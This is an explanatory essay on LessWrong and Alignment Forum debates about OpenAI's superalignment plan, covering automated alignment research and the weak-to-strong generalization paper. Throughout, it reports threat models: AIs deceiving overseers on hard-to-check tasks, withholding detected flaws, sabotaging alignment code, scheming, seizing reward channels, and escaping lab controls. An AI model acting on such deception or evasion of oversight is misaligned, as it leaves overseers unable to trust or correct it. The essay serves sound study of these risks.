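# How LessWrong and the Alignment Forum discussed "superalignment", 2023 to 2025

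## What did OpenAI announce in July 2023, and how did forum posters receive it?

In July 2023, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, introduced the word "superalignment" for the task of getting AI systems much smarter than humans to follow human intent. The research team it set up for the task had the same name and lasted until May 2024. People who worry about advanced AI argued over the word and the plan on two connected websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. LessWrong is a discussion forum, founded in 2009, whose members write about reasoning and, increasingly, about AI. The Alignment Forum is a smaller sister site for technical research. According to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the Alignment Forum officially launched in October 2018 to give established researchers a place to talk about new ideas and newcomers a way in.

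Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. In 2023 the standard method for chatbots was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and mark the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. The method depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

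A superintelligence is an AI system much more capable than humans at nearly all tasks. That is a higher bar than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The Center for AI Safety explained in its newsletter on the announcement that AGI is about breadth of performance. Humans are generally intelligent in that sense.

### The announcement

Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, signed OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) on 5 July. They thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could disempower humanity or even cause human extinction. They also wrote that nobody had a way to steer or control such a system.

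Leike and Sutskever argued that current techniques such as RLHF will not scale to superintelligence because they depend on human supervision, and humans will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. For example, a rater can check a summary against the article it summarizes, but cannot check a long piece of software for a flaw that only a far better programmer would notice. A model that learns from the rater's approval will then learn to produce whatever looks right. Leike and Sutskever added in a footnote that other assumptions might fail too. Models might stop generalizing well once in use, or they might become able to detect supervision during training and undermine it.

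OpenAI aimed to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" in four years, and promised the new team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date. In a footnote, it explained that solving the problem would include providing evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community that the problem is solved. If the researchers fell short of very high confidence, they hoped their findings would at least let everyone "plan appropriately".

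Leike and Sutskever did not propose that people should work out by themselves how to align a superintelligence. They wanted to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that does alignment research, and then use vast amounts of computing power to run it at scale and align superintelligence step by step. (Whether anyone could trust such a system with the job soon became the main quarrel about the plan.) Aligning this first researcher would take three steps:

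1. *A scalable training method.* Where a task is too hard for humans to judge, AI systems help to evaluate the work of other AI systems, which the field calls scalable oversight. The team also wanted to understand how models carry over what they learn from supervised tasks to tasks that nobody can supervise.
2. *Validation.* Automated searches look for problematic behaviour, and also for problematic "internals", meaning signs of trouble in the computations inside the model.
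3. *Stress tests.* The team trains some models to be misaligned on purpose, and checks that its techniques catch the worst kinds of misalignment.

All three steps concern the automated researcher. Beyond the word "iteratively", the announcement contains little about the later stage, in which that researcher aligns something smarter than itself.

### What the new word did

"Superalignment" appears in the announcement only as a title and as the team's name. Leike and Sutskever called the problem itself "superintelligence alignment" and defined it with the question "How do we ensure AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent?" The shorter word caught on, and it separated two meanings that "alignment" alone had blurred. By 2023 OpenAI used "alignment" for the training that made ChatGPT polite and helpful, while many LessWrong posters had long used it for the problem of keeping a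 superintelligence from killing everyone. OpenAI now treated the two as separate work, with the new team's research adding to existing efforts to make current models safer and to deal with problems such as misuse, bias and disinformation.

Some people who did not much trust OpenAI welcomed this. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who cross-posts long commentaries on AI to LessWrong, collected reactions from Twitter in a post dated 11 July, which has 40 comments and a vote score of 150 on LessWrong. Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who often speaks about AI risk, wrote that "the thing they've been calling 'alignment' wasn't what we needed to stay alive", but that superalignment sounded like it was, if it worked. Alex Lawsen did not "love" the name but was glad of the distinction, and especially glad that OpenAI intended the plan to add to its other safety work, not replace it.

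People quoted in Mowshowitz's collection questioned whether the work under the new label would differ from earlier work. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI security, thought the commitment would signal little if OpenAI merely relabelled RLHF. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was willing to bet that the team's output would look useful for OpenAI's products almost immediately. Leike replied that some of it would, such as scalable oversight, but that most of it, such as interpretability and generalization, probably would not.

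Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, asked how the team would know that it was failing. Leike replied that it would look at progress on the separate parts of the research programme, the pace of the technology, and how well the alignment of GPT-5, OpenAI's next large model, went. Mowshowitz thought using GPT-5 as a test was a fatal mistake. He argued that the project existed because success in aligning current models might reveal nothing about superintelligence, so those models could not be used to judge its progress. His objection was reasonable, though it is hard to see what else Leike could have measured in 2023.

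### The LessWrong thread

On the day of the announcement, the LessWrong member beren posted a link to it. The link is listed with 175 points and 69 comments on LessWrong's *AI-Assisted Alignment* tag page, which gathers posts on plans in which AI helps significantly with alignment research. Leike's December 2022 post on why he was optimistic about OpenAI's approach has 98 points and 15 comments on the same page. That post already contained much of the plan, and the July announcement differed mostly in the scale of the commitment and its bluntness about the danger.

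The hopeful replies focused on those points. One commenter had not felt so hopeful in a long time and knew of no clearer sign that a major lab was "actually going to try not to kill everyone". Another called the announcement the frankest official communication about extinction risk from any lab building AGI. A third, who had earlier devised a ten-level scale of how difficult alignment might be, rated the plan at roughly 6.5 and the current state of things at 2.5, and thought 6.5 would be enough "in many possible worlds". Others were far gloomier. One said that everyone would die unless somebody stopped the labs from racing, and that four years was much too short.

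The most hopeful of these comments ended with a wish that DeepMind and Anthropic, OpenAI's main rivals, would "leapfrog" the plan. One poster objected that labs should not compete over superalignment at all, and that if they did, it was weak evidence that everyone was doomed. Another replied that competition on alignment would be fantastic, though competition on capabilities was bad. They meant different things by competition. The objector meant keeping techniques secret or refusing to admit that another lab's were better. The other side meant labs trying hard to show they were working on the problem, so as not to look less responsible than their rivals, and saw no sense in secrecy, since nobody wants the first superintelligence to be misaligned. OpenAI had promised to share its results broadly and counted the safety of other companies' models as part of its work. The posters still disagreed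 about reputation as a motive. Even the defender of competition expected many of the labs' commitments to be unhelpful signalling, and when someone asked who the signalling was for, the answer was potential employees.

Readers also disagreed about whether OpenAI meant to have a working automated researcher in four years or only some understanding of how to build and align one. One commenter reported that an unnamed OpenAI insider had said the goal was to build the researcher. The wording is easy to misread because Leike and Sutskever used "Our goal is to" twice, first for building the automated researcher and later for solving the core challenges of superintelligence alignment. Only the second goal has a deadline. A team that had a good automated researcher in July 2027, and nothing more, would have met the first goal and missed the second.

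Some posters read the four years as a forecast. One at first thought OpenAI meant to build a superintelligence and align it within that time, breaking an earlier promise to pause if alignment proved too hard, but withdrew the complaint after being corrected. Another remarked drily that there was now a concrete timeline for how long everyone was likely to live. Leike, however, explained on Twitter that nobody knew how much time there would be, and that he would "rather have alignment be solved too soon".

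People with quite different views objected to the word "solve". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a sceptic about extinction risk, compared AI with turbojets and cars, which engineers make reliable by continuous refinement and never "solve". Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who takes the risk seriously, strongly agreed that there was no single alignment problem to solve once and for all. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller asked what would happen if OpenAI failed, and demanded a binding promise to abandon capabilities research if the four years ran out without a solution. Mowshowitz would have welcomed such a promise, but worried that it would make it easier for OpenAI to fool itself into declaring success. His worry seems right, because OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether it had succeeded.

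In a long comment in the thread, one poster assumed for the sake of argument that scalable oversight works, that models do not deceive or manipulate their overseers, and that nobody has overlooked a further problem. The poster then asked "aligned to what?" and whose intent the AI would follow. The commenter pictured success as a superintelligence on OpenAI's servers that carries out its operator's wishes, and asked who would get to use it, for what, and how long it would take the American, Russian or Chinese state to steal it. If OpenAI's security and commitment to the common good were inadequate, the commenter argued, solving the technical problem might reduce the risk of extinction only somewhat while raising the risk of suffering on a vast scale. Another poster expected aligned AI to serve a few companies and governments and to leave power with a small oligarchy.

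Leike and Sutskever had allowed for this worry, but as a problem for people outside the team. They wrote that managing the risks would take new governance institutions, and that OpenAI was consulting experts from other disciplines on "sociotechnical" problems. So even as OpenAI defined it, superalignment was necessary for a good outcome but not sufficient. The definition also did not specify which humans' intent was involved.

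### Training misaligned models on purpose

The third step of the plan, deliberately training misaligned models, alarmed some readers more than anything else in it. One wrote four exclamation marks followed by "This seems bad if they mean it." Another doubted that the line about this step was a real quotation, and others replied by pasting it in.

One poster worried that if OpenAI deliberately trained a misaligned model, the model could escape its controls and spread across the internet. The poster argued that such a model could do far more damage than an ordinary one and might itself be an existential risk. The poster later regretted the comment's tone but stood by the concern about a leak.

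Several people defended the tests. One argued that without them, there would be a growing collection of alignment and interpretability techniques that nobody was allowed to check. This commenter believed that ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, already did something similar. Another corrected this, saying that ARC Evals had only tested whether models *can* do things such as copy themselves or carry out a phishing attack, and that a model that phishes because a tester asked it to is not misaligned in the relevant sense. This second commenter thought the interesting experiments would be ones where a model might behave well in training and then overpower a simulated human at the first opportunity. Or it might want one thing, learn in training to do another, and switch back once it thinks training is over.

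The same commenter called the cost-benefit case for such experiments a "slam dunk". It can be put as a comparison. Let *p* be the chance that dangerous misaligned systems turn up anyway, *b* the harm that tested techniques would then prevent, *e* the chance that a laboratory model escapes, and *h* the harm that it would do. The experiment is worth running if

*p* × *b* > *e* × *h*.

The commenter thought the right-hand side was tiny, because misalignment in the lab often adds no risk at all, and thought the experiments were more or less necessary for any strategy that institutions would believe in. The commenter also described two views that would reverse the conclusion. One is that *p* is very low and civilization is so fragile that a little misaligned AI in a lab could bring it down. The other is that laboratory studies hardly help, so *b* is close to zero.

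Posters applied the same reasoning to the comparison with gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. One poster feared that people would create "gain of function for s-risks" (outcomes with suffering on an enormous scale) and call it alignment research. A defender of the tests agreed that this would be terrible. Someone then asked how the tests differed, since making a system better at a particular bad thing is a central example of gain of function. The reply was that it depends on what happens by default. New pathogens and deliberately cruel AI systems mostly do not appear unless somebody makes them, so *p* is low and the experiment is a bad bet. Misaligned AGI, on this view, is coming anyway. Gain-of-function research would make sense too if large companies were already designing lethal germs and putting them in the water supply.

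The reply is coherent, but it gives readers who think misalignment is unlikely much less reason to accept the tests than readers who are already worried. For the less worried, one poster suggested reducing the tests' risk by training the model on a harmless substitute for the dangerous behavior. For example, to test whether oversight catches an AI that plants malicious code, researchers could train one to plant a bug that deletes a particular file, then see whether the overseers notice. How safe the substitute is would vary from case to case.

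Mowshowitz raised two problems that the comparison leaves out. First, such tests seemed fine to him for 2023 models, but he did not think anyone would know with confidence when the models being tested had become dangerous. Second, planting misalignment in a model only tests whether a technique can find the kinds researchers thought to plant, and the kind to fear is one nobody anticipated, in a system smarter than its overseers. This second problem weakens the evidence from a pass much more than from a fail, because there is little reason to trust a technique to find other flaws if it misses one its own designers planted.

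## Could an AI researcher be trusted to solve alignment?

OpenAI planned to hand most alignment research to a model that had passed the company's tests. Leike explained the plan to Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, and answered questions in the LessWrong thread. As announced, OpenAI would build a human-level AI researcher, align it well enough to trust its work, and run a great many copies. The copies would align a somewhat more capable successor, which would align the next one, and so on. Leike expected the industry to produce a capable enough model whether or not his team existed.

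Posters had argued about whether the four-year deadline covered all of this, and Leike told Filan that it did. He wanted the automated researcher mostly finished after three years.

Leike expected AI to take over particular kinds of task rather than replace his staff one by one. He expected the whole industry to automate ordinary machine learning engineering, such as writing and running experiments, while his own team worked on automating the rest, such as deciding which experiments are worth running. People would do whatever was left, which would limit how much research could speed up. If AI does 99% of the work and the human 1% is the bottleneck, output can rise at most a hundredfold, or a thousandfold if AI does 99.9%. Leike was aiming for figures like these, though he admitted that GPT-4 had been "just not very useful" when his team tried it.

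### Checking research and producing it

The plan works only if people can tell good alignment research from bad, including research they could not have done themselves. Leike thought they could, because evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. Choosing a good smartphone is far easier than making one, and reviewing a paper takes much less effort than producing it. Computer scientists make the idea precise with a class of problems called NP. A proposed solution to an NP problem can be checked quickly, but nobody has a quick general way to solve the hardest ones.

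AI could make the checking even easier. If a model writes a program with a bug, a human rater may well miss it, but a second model can write a critique that points it out, and the rater then only has to confirm it. Filan asked what would stop the second model from learning to write critiques that merely sound right. Leike agreed that this was a key problem and proposed a way to measure it. Researchers plant a subtle flaw in a good answer. They train one version of the model to tell the good answer from the flawed one, ask another version for a critique, and compare how often each catches the flaw. If the first catches 90% of the flaws and the critic mentions only 50% (invented figures), the model can detect many problems that it does not report. A small gap is more reassuring, but only about flaws that the model can detect.

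Leike's December 2022 post gave much the same examples, and Mowshowitz found most of them weak. He argued that solutions to NP problems are easy to check because someone has stated exactly what counts as a solution, which nobody has done for alignment. In chess, judging a position takes nearly the same skill as playing. Leike had also cited a 77% rate of agreement on whether to accept an academic paper, which Mowshowitz thought was terrible. When two verdicts disagree, one of them is wrong, so at least 11.5% of all verdicts must be wrong, even though accepting or rejecting is the simplest judgement a reviewer makes.

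His best point was that evaluation could be easier than generation on average without making anyone safe. If checking is easy for 99% of tasks and hard for 1%, an AI could deceive its overseers on the hard 1%.

### Is the researcher itself too dangerous?

Mowshowitz objected to the first step of the plan. He argued that a human-level alignment researcher would also be an AGI and a human-level capabilities researcher, so OpenAI would have to align a dangerous general system before it could get the system's help with alignment. Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, made the same objection to Reuters. Leike replied that alignment "is not binary", and that making a human-level system aligned enough for research is much easier than solving alignment once and for all. Leahy called this a sensible point, then asked how OpenAI would keep the system from exceeding human level.

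Leike cared less about a model's overall capability than about particular skills. He told Filan that knowing more facts than any human does not make a model frightening, but being able to lie coherently or copy itself out of the company's computers does. His team could measure those dangerous skills and compare them with how useful the model was for research.

He also argued that if AI helped alignment and capabilities research equally, alignment would gain more, because far fewer people work on it. That holds if each field gets the same amount of AI labour, but not if labour follows computing power, since OpenAI had promised alignment only a fifth of the computing power it had at the time.

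Mowshowitz also compared the chain of successors to a game of telephone, in which A aligns B, B aligns C, and each aligner is less capable than the system it has to judge. If each handover had, for example, a 5% chance of introducing an unnoticed flaw, the chance of getting through ten handovers without one would be 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. But this assumes that nobody repairs earlier mistakes. One commenter replied that people can recover lost alignment as long as they can get useful intellectual work out of a system. The commenter argued that a misaligned human-level model would lie only about things that are hard to verify, and would struggle to coordinate its lies across many copies. Another commenter cited a claim from research on value learning that a system that starts out close enough to aligned will help correct its remaining errors.

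The same disagreement came up again in late 2025 in the recorded debate *Will we get alignment by default with Adrià Garriga Alonso*. Garriga-Alonso thought some current models were already good "to their core" and that each generation could help align the next. His opponent, the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen, thought current methods were too weak to scale and that there might be only one attempt. They differed mainly over whether a slightly flawed model that helps align its successor tends to fix its flaws or pass them on.

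One poster in the 2023 thread was willing to believe that people could safely build a single human-level researcher, but thought that running a million copies at a thousand times human speed would amount to an unaligned superintelligence. Another poster asked where the thousandfold speed came from, and doubted that copies without long-term memory or any way to communicate could take over. Leike wanted systems that could do thousands of years of work every week. Even one thousand years a week is the output of 52,000 people, compared with a billion in the first poster's scenario.

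Leike proposed giving each copy a small, self-contained task, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment, so that it would not need long-term goals. Filan thought this was in tension with automating 99.9% of research, because working out what an aligned AI requires is a large part of the job. Leike replied that people could put the broader aims into the prompt and judge each suggestion. That works only if someone does the judging, and Leike also said that nobody could look at everything millions of virtual researchers did.

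Oliver Habryka thought OpenAI's plan was hardly better than "let's hope the AI figures it out", because it did not model the hard parts of the problem. He wanted OpenAI to admit that it would be extremely difficult to tell whether it had succeeded, and that AI might become dangerous long before it was useful for safety research. When Lawsen asked what else a short post could have said, Habryka conceded that the hard parts were the ones researchers could not yet describe succinctly. He compared this to asking Einstein for a blog post on relativity before he had come up with it. His objection is hard to answer because no one can show that a plan covers problems researchers can't yet state.

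Leike shared part of the worry. He told Filan that he worried more about not knowing how aligned systems were than about their not being aligned enough. He imagined a company holding back a system that could earn a billion dollars a week. The company thought the system was probably fine but was not quite sure, and its alignment experts, whose checks had been inconclusive, were still worried and wanted more delay. His remedy was better measurement, including tests that the company never used for training.

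### Wei Dai's questions to Leike and Christiano

The most technical exchange in the thread began when Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, asked about two older ideas behind scalable oversight. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. In task decomposition, people and AI assistants break a question into parts small enough to handle, then train a stronger model on the combined answers. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI and had devised a well-known version of task decomposition, joined the discussion.

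Dai had the impression that interest in both ideas had faded outside OpenAI, and suspected the "obfuscated arguments problem" was the reason. A dishonest debater can give an argument with, say, a thousand plausible steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater may know the conclusion is false and still be unable to find the bad step, and then the judge cannot tell who is right.

Leike replied that there had never been good reason to expect these methods to scale indefinitely, and that he did not expect the problem to block alignment research for a while. Christiano thought that indefinite scaling would require major conceptual progress, but saw little sign yet of a practical problem for modestly superhuman systems. Neither claimed that people could oversee a superintelligence with these methods, which only had to work until AI researchers found better ones. Nobody in the thread estimated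 how long that would take.

Christiano agreed with most of Leike's general points, though he complained that Leike listed reasons for optimism without the matching reasons for pessimism. He was also more afraid than Leike of training AI on the results of its actions. Suppose an AI proposes a change to a company's servers. The overseers can read the proposal and approve only what they understand. This is safer, but they will turn down good ideas whose merits only the AI can see, and a less careful competitor will get ahead. Alternatively, they can let the AI make the change and reward it if the performance figures improve. This gets more out of the AI, but the highest reward goes to a system that seizes control of the figures, the reward channel or its own computers.

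In 2023, Christiano did not think either problem was a huge issue. He found it very plausible that people could get huge amounts of research out of AI before takeover became a significant risk. Mowshowitz found that very hard to picture. Leike pointed out in his interview that an automated researcher, unlike a chatbot, does not have to compete in a market, so his team could accept a safer and less capable one. This partly addresses the problems, as long as other companies' less careful systems do not improve much faster.

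Dai then argued that the burden of proof fell on sceptics in practice, because they had little power to change a lab's course except through convincing arguments. But morally, he suggested, labs should have much stronger theoretical foundations before trying to build a human-level researcher in four years, because failure would leave the world with an unaligned AGI or very close to one. OpenAI had accepted the burden of proving any claim that it had solved the problem, but Dai wanted it to meet a burden of proof before starting. A later EA Forum post, *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, argues more bluntly that companies are admitting they cannot solve alignment themselves and are staking humanity's survival on a technique that nobody has ever used.

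### MacAskill's hope and the cost of checking

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI able to solve superalignment would be too smart and too dangerous to trust. The philosopher Will MacAskill objected in a review that they overlook a period when AI is roughly at human level and people can use vast amounts of its labour to align the next generation. In the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill denied that he wanted humanity to rely on this approach alone.

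Lermen answered MacAskill in *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* (LessWrong, 22 September 2025). He argued that too many things would have to be true at once for the plan to work. AI would have to improve slowly, and become good at alignment research before it became dangerous or good at capabilities research. Researchers would need to know what to ask it for and how to verify the results. Other companies would have to refrain from using the same period to race ahead. And alignment would have to be solvable with large amounts of ordinary work. Lermen compared the problem to an excavation site. If the ground is all sand, more diggers will get to the bottom, but if there is bedrock underneath, no amount of human-level labour will help.

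One commenter agreed with the conclusion but thought Lermen had missed the strongest version of the plan, in which a company is really trying and has a lead over its rivals. Such a company might manage to restrict and supervise a near-human AI so that it does not improve itself. The commenter's strongest objection was the amount of expert time the plan would need. An AI trained on experts' approval learns to produce work that experts cannot easily tell from good research, and some of that work will be bad research with well-hidden mistakes. The commenter had found this with language models' mathematical proofs, where the errors were so hard to spot that using the models often seemed to slow the work down. The commenter guessed that the plan was unlikely to speed up research more than threefold, but did not know how to calculate the speedup.

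An illustration with invented numbers shows where such a limit could come from. Suppose an expert needs 30 days to produce a result and 10 days to check one. Working alone, the expert produces 10 results in 300 days. If AI does all the producing, the expert can check 30 results in the same time. The speed-up cannot exceed threefold, however many copies of the AI are running, as long as expert time is the bottleneck and an expert checks everything. More generally, if checking takes a fraction *c* of the time that producing takes, and a share *q* of the AI's results are sound, the speed-up is at most

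*q* / *c*.

If *c* is one third and half the results are sound, it falls to 1.5. If only a quarter are sound, it falls to 0.75, and the expert would have done better without the AI. Leike's thousandfold increase would require *c* to be a thousandth or less.

The labour objection therefore has force only if checking stays laborious. Leike's critique models were meant to make it easier. Another commenter on Lermen's post had the same aim and suggested probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of a mistake. This commenter also used one of Lermen's arguments against him, saying that if AI is going to speed up capabilities first, people should start automating alignment at once. But the commenter also wanted to force companies to stop at some point in the process. Lermen conceded that he had criticized what companies were realistically doing rather than the best possible plan,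 and agreed that AI could help with parts of the problem such as interpretability.

### Carlsmith on research that nobody can test

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already discussed the question at much greater length in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025). He thought there was "a real shot" at succeeding, but also many ways to fail. He proposed another way around the labour problem, letting automated research run while people review it and step in only when they find something wrong. Human checking then no longer holds up the research, but the research moves on before anyone has checked it.

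Carlsmith borrowed Leike's idea of a "minimal viable product" for alignment, meaning an AI at least as good as top human experts at every cognitive task in alignment research. He was cautiously optimistic that people could build one without major conceptual advances that they cannot test. He called research "conceptual" if experiments and formal methods do not help much in judging it. This covers alignment work that looks more like philosophy or futurism, which humans have a worse record of judging, but not Einstein's relativity, because physicists could test its predictions.

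In the LessWrong discussion of Carlsmith's essay, one commenter argued that even ordinary science depends on conceptual thinking. The commenter had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers and found two answers, about 1 and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both numbers. The commenter's explanation was that one of the experiments had not measured reabsorption. Carlsmith replied that once an AI suggests such an explanation, people can probably test it.

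The commenter's rejoinder seems to me the best objection to Leike's premise in any of these threads. If an AI says a paper is missing a key idea and names it, a researcher can usually check, but if it says the paper looks good, the researcher has nothing to check. Carlsmith answered that, if the AI is not deliberately holding ideas back, this problem is no worse for alignment than for other sciences, where companies have strong commercial reasons to overcome it. Another commenter replied that companies can ultimately judge capabilities research by revenue and can recover from failures, while alignment depends on fallible human judgement and may not allow a second try. Capabilities research might therefore be inherently easier to automate. Carlsmith basically agreed, and said this was one reason he wanted restraint on capabilities even if automated alignment works.

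A third commenter suspected an unintentional "shell game" over which alignment work has to happen before the automated researcher exists and which comes after. Filan had asked Leike nearly the same thing in 2023, when he questioned what would be left for a trustworthy researcher to solve if building it took so much work. Leike said that a superintelligence would have to be safe on every kind of task, with far more certainty than a set of experiments can give. Carlsmith added that superintelligences seemed more likely to scheme (hide their real aims from their overseers to pursue them later) and would be better at tampering with the evidence.

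### How far the automation had come by 2026

The plan could fail even without scheming. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that research agents with no wish to sabotage anything could still produce a convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessment, because so many alignment tasks are vague and hard to supervise. A company could then release a misaligned system by accident. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the paper, helped invent debate and has worked on scalable oversight for years.

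By then, AI was doing much of the labs' technical work. The LessWrong post *How hard a problem is alignment* (March 2026) said that AI was helping with alignment mainly through coding and mathematics, and that this help was accelerating rapidly. It also warned that researchers had demonstrated misaligned models sabotaging alignment code. In about April, David Demitri Africa forecast that, on a moderate trend, labs could hand over open-ended machine learning experiments to AI by mid-2027, but not a full research cycle. Later that year, Lermen wrote that the newest models were very close to automating AI research, but that he had seen nothing interesting from the people who had pushed automated alignment. Lermen is a committed critic and can judge only what labs publish. But Leike had also expected AI to handle the engineering first, and his plan needed AI that could also decide what was worth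 investigating.

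## Did weak-to-strong generalization test the right problem?

In December 2023, the Superalignment team released its first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which turned the July plan's question about tasks that nobody can supervise into an experiment. The team had no superhuman model to supervise, so it used a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman AI. Mowshowitz had suggested something similar in July, when he wrote in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* that if he were pursuing this kind of plan, he would first try to get a less capable system to align a more capable one.

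### The experiment

The team followed the same procedure for each task:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels. This model is the weak supervisor, and it makes mistakes.
2. The supervisor labelled new examples, and the team trained a large model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do.

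A student model that copied its supervisor would make the same mistakes and get the same score. Burns and colleagues hoped for better, because a large model has already learned a great deal before it sees any labels. Suppose the task is to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and the small supervisor gets sarcastic reviews wrong. The large student may already recognize sarcasm. If it treats the labels as a rough guide to what the task is, it can get the sarcastic reviews right despite having trained on wrong answers. The team used the term "weak-to-strong generalization" for cases where a student did better than its supervisor.

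They measured it by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

*PGR* = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 percentage points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 60%. PGR is 0% if the student only matches its supervisor and 100% if it reaches the ceiling. A student with a high PGR can still make many errors, and this one is wrong on 28% of the examples. The improvement can also be small. With a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling at 62%, a PGR of 60% would be a gain of 1.2 percentage points.

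### Results on three kinds of task

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and had not yet been trained as chatbots. Training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. The team called some of the small ones "GPT-2-level", though none was GPT-2 itself.

The best results came from 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. When GPT-4 learned from a GPT-2-level supervisor, it typically recovered about half the performance gap. Students recovered more than 20% even when the difference in size between supervisor and student was largest.

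The team then added what they called a confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own answers. In ordinary training, the student moves towards the supervisor's label. With the confidence loss, it moves towards a mixture:

target = (1 − *α*) × supervisor's label + *α* × student's own answer, rounded to yes or no

For the largest students, *α* rose to 0.75 over the first fifth of training, so the supervisor had most influence at the start. Suppose the supervisor gives a 90% chance that a review is favourable, and the student gives 40%. The student's answer is rounded to 0%, so with *α* at 0.75 the target is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 0% = 22.5%. Training then moves the student's estimate down from 40%, further from the supervisor's. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, though it made smaller students'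 results slightly worse. It works only if the student's own guesses are better than the labels.

In chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap. The team also tried using two models of intermediate size, each labelling data for the next, and on chess this worked better than having the supervisor label data for the student directly. This is a small piece of evidence for OpenAI's planned chain of successors, but the intermediate models helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling, the third kind of task.

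Reward modeling is the part of RLHF that predicts which answers human raters will prefer, in this case answers from ChatGPT. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. OpenAI acknowledged in its summary, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), that the confidence method still did not work on this data. Letting the student first read the conversations, without the raters' preferences, raised the share of the gap recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. The team could reach 30 to 40% by also stopping the training at the best moment, but they called this cheating because finding that moment requires the correct labels.

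Stopping training early helped because students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first, then got worse before finishing one pass through the training data. They were starting to learn the supervisor's mistakes.

### Where the comparison with humans breaks down

Burns and colleagues described two ways in which their experiment might be easier than the real problem. The first is that a superhuman model could more easily imitate its human supervisors' errors, because training on human writing will probably make it very good at predicting what people think, including their mistakes. The large models in the experiment had no such practice predicting small models, and the largest students copied their supervisors' errors least.

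The team tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's answer to every prompt, which made copying trivial. Average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%, or from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. A human's opinion will rarely be written into the prompt, but a superhuman model may be able to copy it without seeing it there. This seems the most worrying result in the paper, because the good scores on language tasks depended on the supervisor being hard for the student to copy.

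The second difference is that the large models' training text may already have included the tasks, or something like them. People write a great deal online about simple science questions and whether a review is favourable, but nobody has written down superhuman judgements that a future model could be trained on.

To test this, the team used image recognition. An older vision model with 56.6% accuracy supervised a newer one that had learned from unlabelled images. The student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 41.5%. So a student can use knowledge it did not get from labelled examples, at least when identifying what is in a photograph.

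### What LessWrong readers objected to

One LessWrong commenter thought that this second problem explained much of the success. The paper also reports that, on many tasks, prompting the largest models with five correctly solved examples, without any training on the task, worked about as well as full training. The commenter concluded that the weak supervisor was just drawing out knowledge the large models already had.

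Burns and colleagues would agree with that description, since their aim was to draw out existing knowledge. They also found that prompting with five examples labeled by the weak supervisor worked less well than prompting with five correctly labeled examples, and generally less well than training with the confidence loss. But the commenter's point still limits the language results. If a short prompt is enough to draw out the knowledge, success is little evidence about knowledge that is hard to draw out, which is the kind a superhuman model would have.

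Another objection was about philosophy. The authors said their wider plan assumes, among other things, that people can align a superhuman researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe without first solving hard questions about human values. Wei Dai thinks the question of how an AI should do philosophy is important for alignment. A commenter on the paper had a closely related worry that even if people can put off those questions, the superhuman researcher probably cannot. The commenter thought getting it to answer them well would be a very hard case of weak-to-strong generalization, and did not see how anyone would know whether it had worked.

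Someone replied that the automated researcher might not need philosophy if people used it only for uncontroversial goals such as living longer and making money. That may be a sensible use, but OpenAI planned for the researcher to go on to align a superintelligence. The commenter's doubt about checking also applies to the paper's measure, because PGR is calculated against a ceiling that requires correct labels, and nobody has those for disputed questions in philosophy.

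### How it fits with scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is meant to strengthen the supervisor, while weak-to-strong generalization is meant to improve what the student learns from a weak supervisor. Leike discussed using them together in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post accompanying the paper. For example, people could judge answers with AI help, and a strong model could then learn from those judgements.

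Leike wanted to align models up to about four orders of magnitude (10,000 times) beyond human level, measured in training compute, though he called that figure an educated guess with "sizeable error bars". He put superintelligence at more than ten orders of magnitude beyond human level and left aligning it to the automated researcher. He guessed that plain weak-to-strong training might cover one of the four orders of magnitude, and that the fact that judging work is easier than doing it might cover another one or two. Scalable oversight would have to cover the rest.

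He disliked that using the method on tasks nobody can check takes a "leap of faith". A superhuman model would probably understand when people were taking that leap, which makes it a natural moment for the model to turn on them. He preferred to use the method as one check among several. For example, people could look for contradictions between a model's claims and those of a copy trained by weak-to-strong methods.

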